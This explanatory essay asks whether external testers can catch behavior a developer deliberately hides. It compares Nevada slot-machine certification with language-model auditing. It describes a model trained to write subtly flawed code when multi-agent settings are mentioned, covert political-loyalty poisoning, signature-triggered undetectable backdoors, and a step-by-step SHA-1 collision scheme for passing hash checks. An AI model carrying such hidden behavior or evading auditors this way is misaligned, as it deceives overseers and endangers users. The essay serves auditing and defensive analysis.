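# Can external testers catch behavior a developer deliberately conceals?

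## Who might hide what, and what a tester can see

External testing is the examination of a system by people outside the organization that built it. For example, private laboratories certify slot machines for casinos, and outside auditors test language models for dangerous behavior. Most of this testing is meant to find mistakes. Finding behavior that someone on the developer's side has deliberately hidden is a different task, because that person can guess what the tester will try and keep the behavior from appearing during the tests. Gambling regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and cryptographers have proved theorems about how well such behavior can be hidden in a machine-learning model. Can an external tester catch it, and what access would the tester need?

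In an early example from Nevada, Ronald Harris, an agent of the state's Gaming Control Board, altered slot machines so that they paid a jackpot when someone bet a predetermined sequence of coins. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, he did this through the laptops that the board's agents used to check that machines were operating correctly. Connecting a laptop to a machine installed the cheating program.

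A language model can contain something similar. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,520 further examples so that it wrote secure code for a lone user and flawed code when its prompt suggested that other AI agents would use the output. They then gave it 18 new programming tasks, six times each per setting, changing only the description of the setting. The model wrote flawed code in 0 of 108 attempts when described as working alone, and in nearly all 108 when described as part of a multi-agent system. The flaws, such as a password left in the code, could pass for accidents, and the programs otherwise worked.

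Both are backdoors, which are planted behaviors that appear only when a secret condition, the trigger, is met. Harris's trigger was an exact sequence, but the model's was closer to an idea, that of a multi-agent setting, so nobody could have listed every phrase that would set it off. The model produced no flaws when a prompt used multi-agent jargon but still described a single assistant, and it produced them 97.6% of the time when given five kinds of multi-agent cue left out of its training.

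### What there is to look at

A tester with black-box access can only give the system inputs and watch its outputs. Suppose a slot machine takes one to five coins per spin, and a secret sequence of ten bets triggers its hidden behavior. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences, so a tester betting at random every three seconds would take about eleven months on average to find the right one. If the sequence were two bets longer, it would take more than twenty years.

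Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, make the same point with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company has arranged for the classifier to approve certain unusual inputs, such as applications whose loan amounts have their last digits adjusted in a particular way. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but that sample will almost never include one of these inputs.

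White-box access lets the tester read the internals too. For a slot machine, this means the source code, the text that programmers write. A competent reader who finds a line comparing recent bets with a stored sequence will want to know what it is for. But the machine runs a compiled version of that code, translated into machine instructions that people can read only with difficulty. The Reproducible Builds project points out that most software reaches its users already compiled, with no way to confirm that it matches the source. Its remedy is to make builds reproducible. *Reproducible Build*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies, and adds that this usually requires information about the build environment as well.

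Testers compare two copies of a file using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from each copy. Changing the file changes the hash, so *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) describes hashes as a way to detect whether a message has changed since its hash was computed. Matching hashes are not evidence that the original was free of concealed behavior.

A digital signature ties a file to a signer, who keeps one key secret and publishes another. Only the holder of the secret key can sign, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. According to the glossary entry *digital signature* from NIST, the US standards agency, a signature establishes where the data came from, that nobody has altered it, and that the signer cannot later disown it. If the keyholder signs a rigged program, the signature is still valid. Signatures can also help an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues make a valid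 signature the trigger for the hidden behavior, so a tester may read the code that checks for it and still be unable to produce an input that passes.

A language model also has source code, but it is mostly generic code for training and running the model. The model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training produces from the training code, the data and random choices such as the weights' starting values. A tester who reads the weights won't find a line corresponding to "if other agents are present, add a flaw". In this respect, white-box access to a model is more like access to a compiled program than access to source code.

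Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain simple kinds of model, that a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while running exactly the prescribed code on the prescribed data. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one of these backdoors with two ordinary Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between the tampered and clean models.

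### Four adversaries

How much any of these tools is worth depends on who is doing the hiding.

The hardest case is dishonesty by the developer, the organization that submits the system. The developer writes the source code, chooses the data, runs the build and holds the signing keys, so its internal code reviews, signed releases and build records all come from the party under suspicion. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user, states that it "does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software". Its example is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware product that was itself malicious. SLSA helps against such a producer only when the software is open source, and then only indirectly, by forcing the malicious part into source code that outsiders can read.

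A dishonest developer cannot so easily defeat work that the tester does independently, such as compiling the source and choosing the test inputs. Even then, the tester has to be looking for deceit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. They expect audits at the lower two levels to find some errors but to be less likely to find intentional deception.

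An insider at the developer, by contrast, has to get past honest colleagues. In one SLSA example, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, added a change that redirected funds to themself. Requiring a second reviewer could have caught it, but insiders can get around such rules. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, written for the specification's previous version, describes an administrator who switches off the review requirement, submits the change and switches the requirement back on. It also describes two reviewers who collude. An organization can respond only by requiring more reviewers or senior ones, with diminishing returns.

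An insider with access to the build machine can add hidden behavior without changing the source code. Nobody, including an external tester, can find it by reading the source, but a tester can detect it by compiling the same source elsewhere and comparing hashes.

Harris belongs to another group, insiders at the tester, who can defeat any check they perform or whose tools they maintain. According to a columnist in Casino Vendors' *Ask the Slot Expert*, Harris reprogrammed the device that inspectors used to verify that a machine's chips were unaltered. Controls inside the developer don't prevent this, and a hash comparison doesn't either if the corrupt employee controls the program that makes it. A second tester with separate tools would help. Giving testers deeper access has a drawback, because a dishonest employee can read or touch whatever the laboratory or auditor can.

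The remaining adversary is a compromised supplier, who provides a component, training data or a ready-made model to a developer that may be honest. Staff interviews and signed declarations don't help here, because the developer's staff believe what they say. AI has many suppliers. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them. Because abliteration itself changes the weights, comparing them with the original maker's copy cannot reveal whether someone also added a backdoor.

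A tester might also find concealed behavior by inspecting the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to covertly favor one politician and had another language model rate 100 random training examples for anything concerning. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher fractions. But the paper also cites a finding that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. If 250 poisoned documents were spread among ten million, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none of them.

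The roles also depend on the observer. The company that trains the bank's loan classifier is a dishonest developer to the bank and a compromised supplier to a regulator who examines the bank.

### Three questions that people run together

The claim that a system "passed its audit" can be about any of three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the other two.

A tester searching the examined copy for concealed behavior may not know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger tried five standard black-box techniques on their disloyal models and detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favored. Wang and Mannby had a more capable model act as auditor, reading 36 unlabeled outputs at a time. When asked whether a hidden policy was present, the auditor answered yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean one, so its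 answers barely distinguished the two models. It was much better at describing the trigger, naming the multi-agent setting in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. But the experimenters had deliberately included outputs from both settings in the sample, and a tester who had never thought of the trigger would have no reason to do that.

Testers need to know whether the deployed copy is the one they examined. An inspector can check this for a slot machine on a casino floor by comparing hashes. In Harris's scheme, even a flawless laboratory examination of the original game would have missed the tampering, which came afterwards. Similar mismatches have occurred in AI, not all of them sinister. In April 2025 LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, said that the version of Meta's Llama 4 on its leaderboard had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference"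 and that Meta should have made this clearer, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Most customers use a model through an API, an interface on the provider's computers that takes requests and returns text, so they have no file to hash. Testers can look for statistical fingerprints instead. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that asks the official service and a suspected reseller the same questions, chosen because the genuine model answers them consistently. It caught all 155 substitutions of economic interest and raised no false alarm in 16 honest comparisons. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that a provider is harder to catch if it swaps in a cheaper model for only a small share of requests. A mismatch also does not necessarily mean fraud, because honest providers run the same model in different configurations. Finally, the *KBF* method uses the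 official service as its standard, which is the wrong standard if the developer itself serves one model to auditors and another to everyone else.

Even the same model file may behave differently on different hardware. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that uses tiny differences in how processors round numbers to make a model give conflicting predictions for the same chosen input, with success rates above 90%.

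Testers can check whether a system was made as its developer claims by using provenance, a verifiable record of the ingredients, tools and people involved. The standard example of why this matters is SolarWinds, a software company whose build platform was compromised by attackers. In SLSA's summary, an implant added malicious behavior during every build. Reviewing the source would not have revealed this, and neither would comparing a customer's copy with the company's release, since the release itself was tainted. But provenance does not expose a dishonest developer who writes malicious code into the official source, because an accurate record will show that the product came from that source.

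### Four views

People who have thought about the problem come down in different places, partly because they have different adversaries and questions in mind.

- Certification works: a competent laboratory examines the system, inspectors confirm that the approved copy is the one in use, and licensing gives everyone involved a great deal to lose.
- Inspection can be defeated in principle, because a capable adversary can build a backdoor that no feasible test, and for some models no reading of the weights, will reveal.
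- Testers should check the making rather than the product, since it is easier to verify where a program or model came from than to search the finished thing for something hidden.
- Audits find enough in practice: real concealment is seldom as perfect as the proofs allow, and skilled auditors with good access will catch much of it.

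## The case for certification: how regulators test slot machines

Suppose a company builds a slot machine for Nevada's casinos and hides a jackpot in it that a secret sequence of bets will trigger, as in Ronald Harris's scheme. The Nevada Gaming Commission adopts the regulations for such machines, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board evaluates the machines and oversees the private laboratories that test them.

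Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new device. The manufacturer must review any code that an outside contractor writes for it and record what each contractor worked on, so the state can trace one programmer's work through many machines. If the Commission finds a contractor unsuitable, every manufacturer must drop that contractor, and the state will approve no new device containing the contractor's code. Already approved devices that contain the code may lose their approval.

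### What the rules make testable

Nevada states what a slot machine must do, so a tester can check the machine against that description instead of having the open-ended job of looking for anything suspicious.

The description starts with the control program, which the regulation defines as any software, in source or compiled form, that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss. This includes every step from the random number to the payment, along with accounting, error handling, the game's operating system and the functions that verify the software. It excludes graphics, sound and animation unless players need them to understand the game. A manufacturer may change this artistic software without asking for approval, which is safe only as long as the artistic software can't influence the control program.

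Every wager available on the machine must also have a theoretical payout of at least 75%, and the manufacturer must be able to demonstrate this mathematically. For example, a simple machine that costs one credit to play might pay 2,000 credits with a probability of 1 in 8,000 and 5 credits with a probability of 13 in 100. Its theoretical payout is 2,000/8,000 + 5 × 0.13 = 0.25 + 0.65 = 0.90, or 90%. A tester who has the prize table and the reel layout can redo this calculation and then check that the program uses the same numbers.

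The 75% minimum is a loose limit. ArcaMax, a news syndicator, reported a university study which found that Nevada's slot machines have kept an average of 6.55% of the money bet since 2004, so they paid out more than 93%. The demonstration is more useful because it commits the manufacturer to specific odds. It would not expose the hidden jackpot, though, because the company can leave the jackpot out of the published odds and ordinary play would almost never trigger it.

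Two other rules come closer. All possible outcomes must be available at the start of every play, and a machine must not alter any of its functions according to its actual hold. The actual hold is the share of wagers the casino has kept on that machine so far, while the theoretical hold is the share implied by the odds. A machine that started paying out less after a run of big wins would break the second rule even if its long-run payout were correct. A tester would need a great many games to notice this by playing, but one with the source code can find each place where the program reads its accounting records and check that none of them affects the outcome of a game.

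The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) has the same rule about actual hold, and a broader one. Its *Gaming Device Control Programs* prohibits anything from influencing the machine's source of random outcomes, such as the amount bet or the history of play. A secret sequence of bets is a history of play, so the hidden jackpot would clearly violate this rule. The tester then has to confirm that the outcome depends only on the random number, which is much easier than ruling out every possible trick.

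### In the laboratory

The manufacturer takes the machine to an independent testing laboratory. The *Composite Submission Requirements Document* (2020) describes what Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), one of the big laboratories, asks for, though each jurisdiction can add requirements. GLI wants all the source code, commented so that a reader without deep knowledge of the platform can follow it, and an edit history that records who changed each module, when and why.

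GLI reviews the random number generator by reading its code, testing the numbers it produces, and confirming that the machine contains the same code GLI read.

The reviewer follows each random number from the generator to the result the player sees. Under Ontario's rules, for example, the reviewer must account for every place where the program calls the generator, and check that no other routine modifies the outcome or bypasses the random number. The program must also contain no cheat code or "Easter egg", a feature that a programmer has hidden in the code, that can affect how the machine operates. The routine behind the hidden jackpot would fail all these checks. The company could try to disguise it, for instance as an arithmetic error that only an unusual series of bets triggers, and catching it would then depend a good deal on the reviewer's skill.

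The choice of reviewer also matters. Ontario accepts reviews from an accredited laboratory, or from a person or group that the supplier authorizes and that was not directly involved in developing the device. This is a sensible way to catch an Easter egg added by one programmer, but a company that is itself hiding something could choose its own reviewer.

For the statistical tests, GLI gives the example of a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49, with repeats allowed. GLI would want a file of 51 million draws, or 255 million numbers. A fair generator should produce each of the 49 values about 5.2 million times, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 2,260, or 0.04%. If one number came up 0.2% too often, a bias too small for any gambler to detect, the excess would be more than four times the typical chance variation.

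Nevada specifies a chi-squared test, which combines the deviations of all the values into a single figure:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With 49 possible values, a fair generator scores about 48 on average and exceeds 65 about one time in twenty. Nevada sets its limit at this 95% confidence level, so a single failure is weak evidence of a fault. Repeated failures or a very large score would be strong evidence.

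The manufacturer writes a small program to draw the numbers from the generator. A dishonest manufacturer could write one that draws them from somewhere else, so GLI also asks for the program's source code and checks that it produces numbers in the same way as the real game.

Even so, the statistical tests can miss two problems. The collection program only gathers draws and doesn't play through a secret series of bets, so it would never trigger the hidden jackpot. The tests also can't rule out that someone knows the numbers in advance, even if their distribution is perfectly even. A software generator computes its numbers from a starting value, so anyone who knows its internal state can compute the next number. Since July 2020, Ontario has required newly submitted programs to use cryptographically strong generators. Future values must not be predictable from the initial state or from past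 values, and the generator must periodically mix in unpredictable input from outside. Nevada will require a cryptographically secure generator in devices approved from January 1, 2027.

Reviewing the source code is of little use if the machine runs a different program. GLI therefore compiles the source itself, hashes the resulting files and compares the hashes with those of the files the manufacturer compiled. (Gambling documents call these hashes "signatures", but they are not digital signatures.) If they match, the supplied source produced the supplied program. If a dishonest manufacturer adds a secret jackpot only to the compiled program, the hashes will differ. To pass this check, it has to put the jackpot in the source, where the reviewer has a chance to read it.

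However, GLI may also ask the manufacturer for the compiler and, for unusual platforms, the computer to run it on. A matching hash then shows only that the program is what this particular compiler produces from the source. If the compiler itself added the extra jackpot, it would add it to both the manufacturer's build and GLI's, and the hashes would still match.

GLI also accepts two alternatives. In a witnessed build, GLI's staff watch the manufacturer compile the program and take the hashes during the build. This reveals less than an independent compilation because the manufacturer owns the machine and everything installed on it, including the tools. The parties can instead agree on a method for showing that the two programs are "functionally identical". One honest reason to want this is that some compilers write the date and time into the program, so two builds of the same source never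 match exactly. But the tester then has to explain every remaining difference, and changing a single instruction can skip a check or trigger code that would otherwise never run.

Nevada's regulation is similarly loose. It requires the laboratory to attest that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the production software it tested, but it doesn't define "materially". To catch concealment, regulators should require matching hashes by default, and a laboratory that accepts less should have to justify every byte that differs.

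### Submission, field test and approval

After the laboratory certifies the machine, the manufacturer applies to the Nevada Gaming Control Board. The Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) require a deposit of at least $13,000, the mathematics of every prize table, and a report explaining how the machine complies with each applicable rule. The manufacturer must also describe, under penalty of perjury, how the machine and each of its control programs work, in both technical and lay language.

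The Board's staff check that the submission is complete and that the laboratory certified the device properly. The Chair may also require up to two working models, and the Board's laboratory may take them apart and destroy components. But the Board has said that it will rely on the independent laboratory's results "to the fullest extent possible", according to a 2024 summary of its guidelines on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. In its *NODE Initiative* (2024), the Nevada Gaming Control Board promised to evaluate changes to existing slot machines within one business day of a complete application. Applications had to include the source code at the time, but nobody can read a game's source carefully in a day. The written list of required items in the 2026 instructions for new devices does not mention source code. In practice, one outside organization reads the code, and if its reviewer misses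 the secret jackpot, probably nobody else will read the code.

The Chair may also order a field test, in which a casino offers the machine to the public for up to 180 days. During the test, the manufacturer may not modify the machine without written approval, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it. The Board's instructions waive the test if another jurisdiction with materially the same standards has approved the machine and at least ten units have run there for 30 days in compliance with the local rules. Field tests are good at finding faults that appear only with real players and real money, but they are a poor way to find a secret jackpot because the people who know the sequence can wait until the test ends.

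The perjury rule, by contrast, can have an effect even if nobody finds anything. After its evaluation, the Board's laboratory writes an explanation of how the device operates and sends it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 15 business days to correct any mistakes and return it, vouching for its accuracy under penalty of perjury. A company that has hidden a jackpot must either reveal it or swear to a false account. If the trick is discovered years later, the state can revoke approval simply because the device does not operate as the manufacturer certified, and it can use the sworn statement against the company. The manufacturer has to vouch for the explanation only "to the best of its knowledge". This fairly protects a company whose own programmer has deceived it, but the oath puts no pressure on that programmer unless he or she signs it.

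In most cases the Chair then approves the device without a vote of the Board or Commission. After approval, a manufacturer that learns the device no longer complies must tell the Board within three business days. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes (*NRS 463.305*), the Board keeps a list of approved devices and can have a machine removed from a casino once its approval is suspended or revoked.

### Checks on the casino floor

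The dishonest company's remaining option is to get an honest program approved and then install a different one. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* address this in Technical Standard 1 (February 2026). Whenever a machine powers up or resets, or someone opens its door, it must verify that all its control programs, data and graphics are authentic copies of the approved ones. It does this by computing hashes of at least 160 bits, and it must refuse to run any control program that fails this check. Checking the graphics partly makes up for their exemption from the definition of a control program.

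These automatic checks protect strongly against a thief or a casino employee who swaps a file, because that person would also have to defeat the checking mechanism, which the standard requires to resist unauthorized alteration. They protect much less against the manufacturer, which built the mechanism. The standard therefore also requires a check on demand, in which a person has the machine produce hashes of its software and compares them with the approved values.

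Some casinos run games from a central server, and an insider with access to it could alter many machines at once. The standard requires the server to check its control programs at least every 24 hours. Administrator access requires at least two people to be present and taking part, and a log must record who added, removed or altered a control program, when and why. An insider would therefore need an accomplice or a careless colleague, and would leave a trace. That trace may not last, because casinos have to keep these logs for only 90 days. The standard also allows the server to protect its stored hashes with a public-key system whose key is as short as 512 bits. If the system is RSA, the most familiar one, that is far too short, because researchers broke an RSA key of that length in 1999.

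### Do SHA-1 collisions help a cheat?

The laboratory's report must list the SHA-1 hash of each applicable file as it would appear after installation, unless the Chair approves another method. SHA-1 has a known weakness that lets people make two different files with the same hash. Researchers from the Dutch institute CWI and Google published the first such pair in 2017. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a more dangerous version, in which they could choose two different beginnings and compute filler for each that made the hashes match. This took roughly 2⁶³ steps of computation.

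This doesn't help someone alter a machine that another company built. The approved file and its hash already exist, so the attacker would have to find a second file with the same hash. Trying files at random would take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, and the known collision attacks offer no practical shortcut.

A dishonest manufacturer is in a better position because it writes both files. It could proceed as follows:

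1. Write a clean program and a rigged one, with the differences confined to an early part of the file, and pad that part to the same length in both.
2. Compute several hundred bytes of filler for each program, chosen so that SHA-1 reaches the same internal state after processing either one.
3. Put identical content after the filler. SHA-1 works through a file from beginning to end, so once the states agree and the rest is the same, the final hashes agree too.
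4. Submit the clean program for certification, and install the rigged one in casinos.

The laboratory would correctly read clean source code, compile it, get a matching file and record its hash. When an inspector later checks the rigged machine's SHA-1 hash, it would be on the approved list. The only odd thing in the source would be a block of meaningless data, which the company could pass off as part of a small embedded image. The scheme takes skill because the laboratory's compilation has to reproduce the clean file exactly, including the meaningless data. But a well-funded company could manage it, so a plain SHA-1 comparison cannot rule out a swap by the manufacturer.

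The on-demand check must also support HMAC SHA-1, which mixes a key into the calculation. In simplified form,

HMAC(key, file) = SHA-1(K₂ ‖ SHA-1(K₁ ‖ file))

where K₁ and K₂ are two blocks derived from the key, and ‖ means that one piece of data follows another. SHA-1 now processes K₁ before it reaches the file, so it arrives at the file in a different internal state from the one for which the manufacturer computed its filler. The filler no longer cancels the difference, and the clean and rigged programs will almost certainly give different answers.

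This works only if the inspector picks a fresh key that the manufacturer could not have predicted. If the manufacturer knew the key in advance, it could compute filler for that key. Technical Standard 1 names the algorithm but does not specify who chooses the key or when. The inspector also needs a trusted copy of the approved program, not just a list of approved SHA-1 hashes, to calculate the right answer for the new key.

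The machine calculates the hash itself, so a rigged program could store the approved answer and return it on request. A fresh key also prevents this, because the program cannot store answers for keys that nobody has chosen yet. The program could still keep a complete copy of the approved software and run the calculation on that. The standard requires a machine to search its alterable storage for programs that should not be there, but the machine's own software does the searching. An inspector who suspects the manufacturer would do better to read the storage with separate equipment, and GLI asks manufacturers to document how a third party can verify every program storage device.

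Recording SHA-256 hashes as well is a simpler remedy for collisions alone. The attacks on SHA-1 do not work against SHA-256, and Nevada's regulation already lets the Chair approve another method. GLI's document lists three acceptable choices: SHA-256, SHA-1 and the even weaker MD5.

### Watching the money

Monitoring a machine's payouts is a check that doesn't depend on its code. Nevada requires this for games that involve skill. After every 10,000 games on a given prize table, the machine must compare its actual payout percentage with the theoretical one. If the two differ by more than four percentage points three times in a row, the machine must stop accepting play until someone resolves the problem.

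With $1 bets, four points over 10,000 games is $400. An error that steadily overpaid by more than that would set off the alarm within about 30,000 games. A thief who took $300 from each batch of 10,000 games would probably not set it off. A thief who took $5,000 in a single win might not either, because the win would push the payout 50 points too high for only one batch, and the alarm goes off only after three high batches in a row.

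Technical Standard 1 doesn't require this alarm on ordinary slot machines. These machines must keep running totals of the money wagered and paid, so a casino can make the comparison itself, but chance makes the results hard to interpret. If the outcome of a single game has a standard deviation of five times the bet, the average payout over 10,000 games will typically differ from the expected payout by five percentage points by chance.

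A machine with a hardware random number generator, which is based on a physical process, must also run a chi-squared test on its latest 10,000 outcomes and stop after two consecutive failures. This catches a generator that has broken down. With 49 possible values, each value's count would typically vary by about 7% by chance, so the test is about 160 times less sensitive than GLI's test of 51 million draws.

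All these monitors run on the machine they are meant to check, so records kept elsewhere are better evidence against a dishonest manufacturer. Nevada requires machines to be able to send their totals to a casino's central metering system.

### Who pays the laboratory

The laboratory's own honesty needs checking because so much depends on its work. The Nevada Gaming Commission requires a laboratory to be independent of every manufacturer, distributor and casino operator, including those that do no business in Nevada. The laboratory's staff, managers and owners may have no financial interest in such companies and no part in designing their products. A laboratory that tests devices must hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It must run background checks that exclude, among others, people who have committed gambling offenses or misled the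 Board, and it must have peers review its employees' work. For one year after leaving a manufacturer, an employee may not test products he or she worked on there.

The Board must approve a laboratory's test methods before the laboratory uses them, and may enter the laboratory's premises at any time. This prevents laboratories from attracting customers with easier tests. But a manufacturer who learns the approved procedure can design something that gets past it. The rules allow for some tests a manufacturer may not expect, since they require the laboratory to report any testing beyond the Board's checklists.

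But the manufacturer pays the laboratory a fee that the two agree on without the Board, and it can take its next game to another laboratory. A laboratory that questions a block of meaningless data, or refuses to accept "functionally identical" files, delays its customer's product and may lose the customer.

Laboratories also have reasons to resist this pressure. A laboratory certifies under penalty of perjury that it followed the Board's requirements and that the product complies, and it must immediately report any attempt to influence it improperly. If the Commission finds it unsuitable, it loses its registration, manufacturers must cut ties with it, and the devices it certified may lose their approval. Knowingly certifying a rigged machine would therefore put its whole Nevada business at risk. These penalties strongly deter outright corruption, but they are less effective against a laboratory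 that tests less thoroughly than it could, because a reviewer who misses a well-hidden trigger has usually broken no rule. Nevada could remove much of the conflict of interest by having the Board assign laboratories and set their fees, while still charging manufacturers for the work.

### Updates that go live first

For some software, certification now comes after the public has started using it. The Nevada Independent reported that manufacturers had complained about delays and that their trade association pushed for faster approvals. In 2023 the Board introduced a scheme called ACES for equipment such as cashless wagering systems. The head of the Board's technology division said the goal was to make software regulation more tolerant of risk, according to Vixio's *Streamlined Gaming Reforms Coming To Nevada*.

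The Nevada Gaming Control Board's 2026 instructions apply the scheme to interactive gaming, in which people play over communications networks instead of at a slot machine. If a change affects regulated files but has no regulatory impact, such as a performance update to the operating system, the manufacturer can deploy it as soon as it notifies the Board. If a change has a minor regulatory effect, the manufacturer needs the Board's approval before deploying it, but not a laboratory certificate. In both cases the manufacturer has 180 days to submit the laboratory's certification. Updates that affect the calculation of gaming revenue or add a new regulated feature do not qualify for either procedure.

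This is a reasonable trade-off for an honest company, since players stay exposed while a security fix waits months for a laboratory. But the manufacturer decides which category a change belongs in, so a dishonest one could avoid laboratory review of a change for up to six months. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Approval Categories for Equipment and Systems (ACES) Initiative* (2023), the notice that began the scheme, states that passing off a larger change as a harmless one is a violation, but somebody has to notice the deception. A company could add a hidden function in one update and remove it in the next, before any laboratory looks.

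The required paperwork offers the best protection against this. Manufacturers must send the Board the hashes of the changed files with each notification, and list all the interim updates when they apply for certification. A laboratory could use these records to demand the source code of every version that went live, compile each one and check the results against the hashes. If it examines only the latest version, it will certify a clean program without examining the one people played.

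## The case against inspection: proofs that a backdoor can be hidden

Nevada's laboratories read source code because playing a machine is a poor way to find a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of 8 bets of one to five coins. There are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible sequences, so a tester who makes a million random bets has about a 92% chance of hitting the right one. Each extra bet takes the cheat a few seconds and multiplies the tester's work by five. With 20 bets, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences, and the chance that a million random bets will hit the right one falls to about one in 100 million.

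Reading the code removes most of this advantage, but a machine-learning model's weights have no readable line that would reveal a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from a tester who only runs it, and in some simple models from a tester who reads every weight.

Earlier researchers had often called a backdoor undetectable when existing detectors missed it, and then somebody would build a better detector. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every feasible detector, including ones not yet invented, so they needed a precise definition of "undetectable".

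### What "undetectable" means

Take the bank's loan classifier again, and let +1 mean "approve" and −1 mean "reject". The definition involves four algorithms:

- *Train* is the honest training algorithm. It takes examples from the bank's data and returns a classifier, h.
- *Backdoor* is the dishonest trainer's replacement. It takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier, h̃, together with a secret key.
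- *Activate* takes any input x and the secret key, and returns a slightly altered input x′ for which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). "Slightly" means within a distance fixed in advance, such as a maximum number of changed entries.
- The *distinguisher* is the tester's algorithm. It receives a model that came from either Train or Backdoor, and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean".

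A distinguisher that always outputs 1 catches every backdoored model and is useless. What counts is how much more often it raises the alarm on backdoored models than on clean ones:

advantage = | Pr[output is 1 on h̃] − Pr[output is 1 on h] |

Wang and Mannby's auditor, for example, had an advantage of only about 0.1, because it flagged the clean model almost as often as the backdoored one. A backdoor is undetectable if every feasible distinguisher has a negligible advantage. "Feasible" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which the trainer can raise. A distinguisher is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰ and the reciprocal of every other fixed power of n.

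The definition has three levels, which differ in what the distinguisher has access to. At the weakest level, it gets only averages over the data, such as the classifier's accuracy, which is roughly what the bank gets from its sample of past applications. The other two levels correspond to black-box and white-box access.

The definition covers every feasible algorithm, including those designed by a tester who knows exactly how Backdoor works. Only the key is secret, so publishing the method doesn't help anyone detect a backdoor. Measuring accuracy is one way to try to tell two models apart, so an undetectably backdoored model must be practically as accurate as an honest one, and inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in the ordinary data.

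Undetectability is also always relative to a particular training algorithm, Train, so a proof about one algorithm doesn't carry over to another. This matters a good deal for the white-box results.

### A backdoor that no test will trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that needs no cryptography. Suppose a model takes 100,000 numbers as input, each positive or negative. The trainer divides them into 2,048 groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each group. The backdoor activates only if the count of positive numbers in every group matches the trainer's choice for that group.

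Each group has an even chance of matching, so the chance that any given input triggers the backdoor is 1 in 2²⁰⁴⁸, a number with 617 digits. But the keyholder can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. One further number determines which answer the model gives, so the keyholder never has to change more than 2,049 of the 100,000 numbers. The trigger works like a secret betting sequence, except that the keyholder can add it to any input.

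Using the backdoor leaks its secret, as happens with a betting sequence. A company that sold doctored loan applications would give every customer an example, and someone who collected enough of them could work out the pattern and start a rival business.

Digital signatures solve this problem. The trainer generates a signing key, which stays secret, and a verification key, which goes into the model. The model treats every input as having three parts: the bulk of the content, w; a single bit, y, for the answer the keyholder wants; and a slot, σ, long enough for a signature. It then computes

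h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a loan approved, the keyholder sets y to 0, signs (w, 0), and writes the signature into the slot, which could be digits that nobody looks at. On every other input, the model gives the same answer as the honest classifier.

If forging signatures is infeasible, no feasible test can find this backdoor by querying the model. The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so a tester who tells them apart must have submitted such an input. The tester doesn't have the signing key, so that input contains a forgery. A forger could therefore build the backdoored model from the public verification key, run the tester's procedure on it, and find a forged signature among the queries.

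Running more tests doesn't change this. For a signature scheme at the common 128-bit security level, the best known attacks take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and a tester carrying out a trillion steps a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. The tester also can't find the trigger gradually, because a signature with one wrong bit gets the same response as random digits.

The exact theorem is that if strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. "Strongly unforgeable" means that someone who has seen signatures on any messages of their choice still can't feasibly produce a new valid one, even a second signature on a message already signed. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The theorem's only assumption about the model is that its inputs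 have room for the signature.

A backdoor is "non-replicable" if seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two attackers who both have the backdoored model, one of whom can also ask the keyholder to alter any number of inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if that attacker is at most negligibly more likely than the other to find a new pair of similar inputs that get opposite answers. Handing back an input the keyholder has already altered doesn't count. The definition uses a comparison because outsiders may find such pairs without the keyholder's help. Many models have natural weak spots, called adversarial examples, where a small change to the input produces a wrong answer.

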